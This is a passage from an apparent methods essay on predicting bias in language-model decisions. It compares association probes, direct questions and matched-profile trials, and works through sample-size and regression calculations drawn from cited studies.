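An evaluator could also run a small trial of the task itself with matched profiles. The housing requests were a trial of this kind, and 15 of the 16 models showed a gap, regardless of their answers to the racism questionnaire.

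Such a trial need not cost much more to run than a probe. Bai and colleagues used 200 prompts per stereotype for their word lists, and Jung and colleagues used 200 per model for housing. Abdullah X measured both associations and decisions in eight models for about seven dollars. Using a probe mainly saves researchers the work of writing realistic cases.

| Option | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
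| Association probe | A word list for each stereotype and a few hundred short prompts | Whether the model uses the association, and any bias the words don't cover |
| Direct question | About a dozen questions for each task | Bias that training has taught the model to deny |
| Trial with matched profiles | Realistic cases, and hundreds or thousands of prompts | Small gaps, and decisions unlike those in the trial |

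Larger trials can detect smaller gaps. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only one of the two applicants in 5.8% of pairs, which produced a racial gap of 2.12 percentage points. With *n* pairs, the 95% margin of error around such a gap is about 1.96 × √(0.058/*n*). For 200 pairs that is 3.3 points, so a trial of that size would probably have missed the gap. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,000 pairs. A model can still get through that many in an afternoon, and the trial measures hiring decisions directly instead of relying on a correlation with them.

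The harder limitation is that a trial with job applicants may reveal little about how the model would decide on loans. Bai and colleagues proposed their probe for decisions that nobody has thought to test, and a trial loses much of its advantage for those decisions.

### Putting all three into one prediction

None of the studies discussed so far enters an association probe, a direct question and a trial into one prediction. With each model as one case, the regression would be:

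bias in new decisions = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × association score + *b*₂ × stated intention + *b*₃ × bias in the trial

Here *b*₁ is the expected difference in bias between two models that gave the same direct answers and did equally well in the trial, but whose association scores differ by one unit. If it is close to zero, the probe adds almost nothing to the prediction. The new decisions should be of a different kind from those in the trial, such as loan decisions if the trial used job applicants. Otherwise the trial could predict better just because it measures the same thing as the outcome.

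Andric's altruism study comes closest to answering this question. It has association scores, self-ratings and behavior for the same 24 models, but it has no trial and reports only pairwise correlations. Self-ratings correlated with behavior at 0.36, associations correlated with behavior at 0.22, and the two predictors correlated with each other at 0.34. In a regression calculated from these correlations, self-ratings alone account for 13.2% of the variance in behavior, and adding associations raises this to 14.3%. With both predictors included, the standardized weights are 0.32 for self-ratings and 0.11 for associations.

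The direct question predicted behavior better than the probe did, but a sample of 24 models is too small to establish much. The 95% interval for the probe's weight runs from about −0.34 to 0.56, and a study would need roughly 600 models to reliably detect a gain that small. Even the correlation for self-ratings wasn't statistically significant.

Andric also reports that models overestimate their altruism, rating it at 77.5% but making the generous choice 65.6% of the time. The first number is an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage. A model that rates itself 5.65 hasn't predicted that it will make the generous choice 77.5% of the time, so the gap is little evidence of overestimation.

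In a regression that includes the direct answer, the probe gets a positive weight only if its correlation with behavior exceeds the product of the direct answer's correlations with behavior and with the probe. In the altruism data, that product is 0.36 × 0.34, or 0.12, and the probe's correlation with behavior is higher, at 0.22. In the Straattaal study by Oldenhof and colleagues, word associations and direct ratings correlated at 0.58 without labels. If direct ratings of that kind correlated with decisions at 0.40, the probe's correlation with decisions would have to exceed 0.23 for it to get a positive weight.

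The two measures may overlap much less on race and gender, where models often pass direct tests but fail the word lists. If the measures didn't overlap at all, a probe that predicted decisions only as well as the IAT does in people, with a correlation of about 0.10, would add one percentage point to the variance explained.
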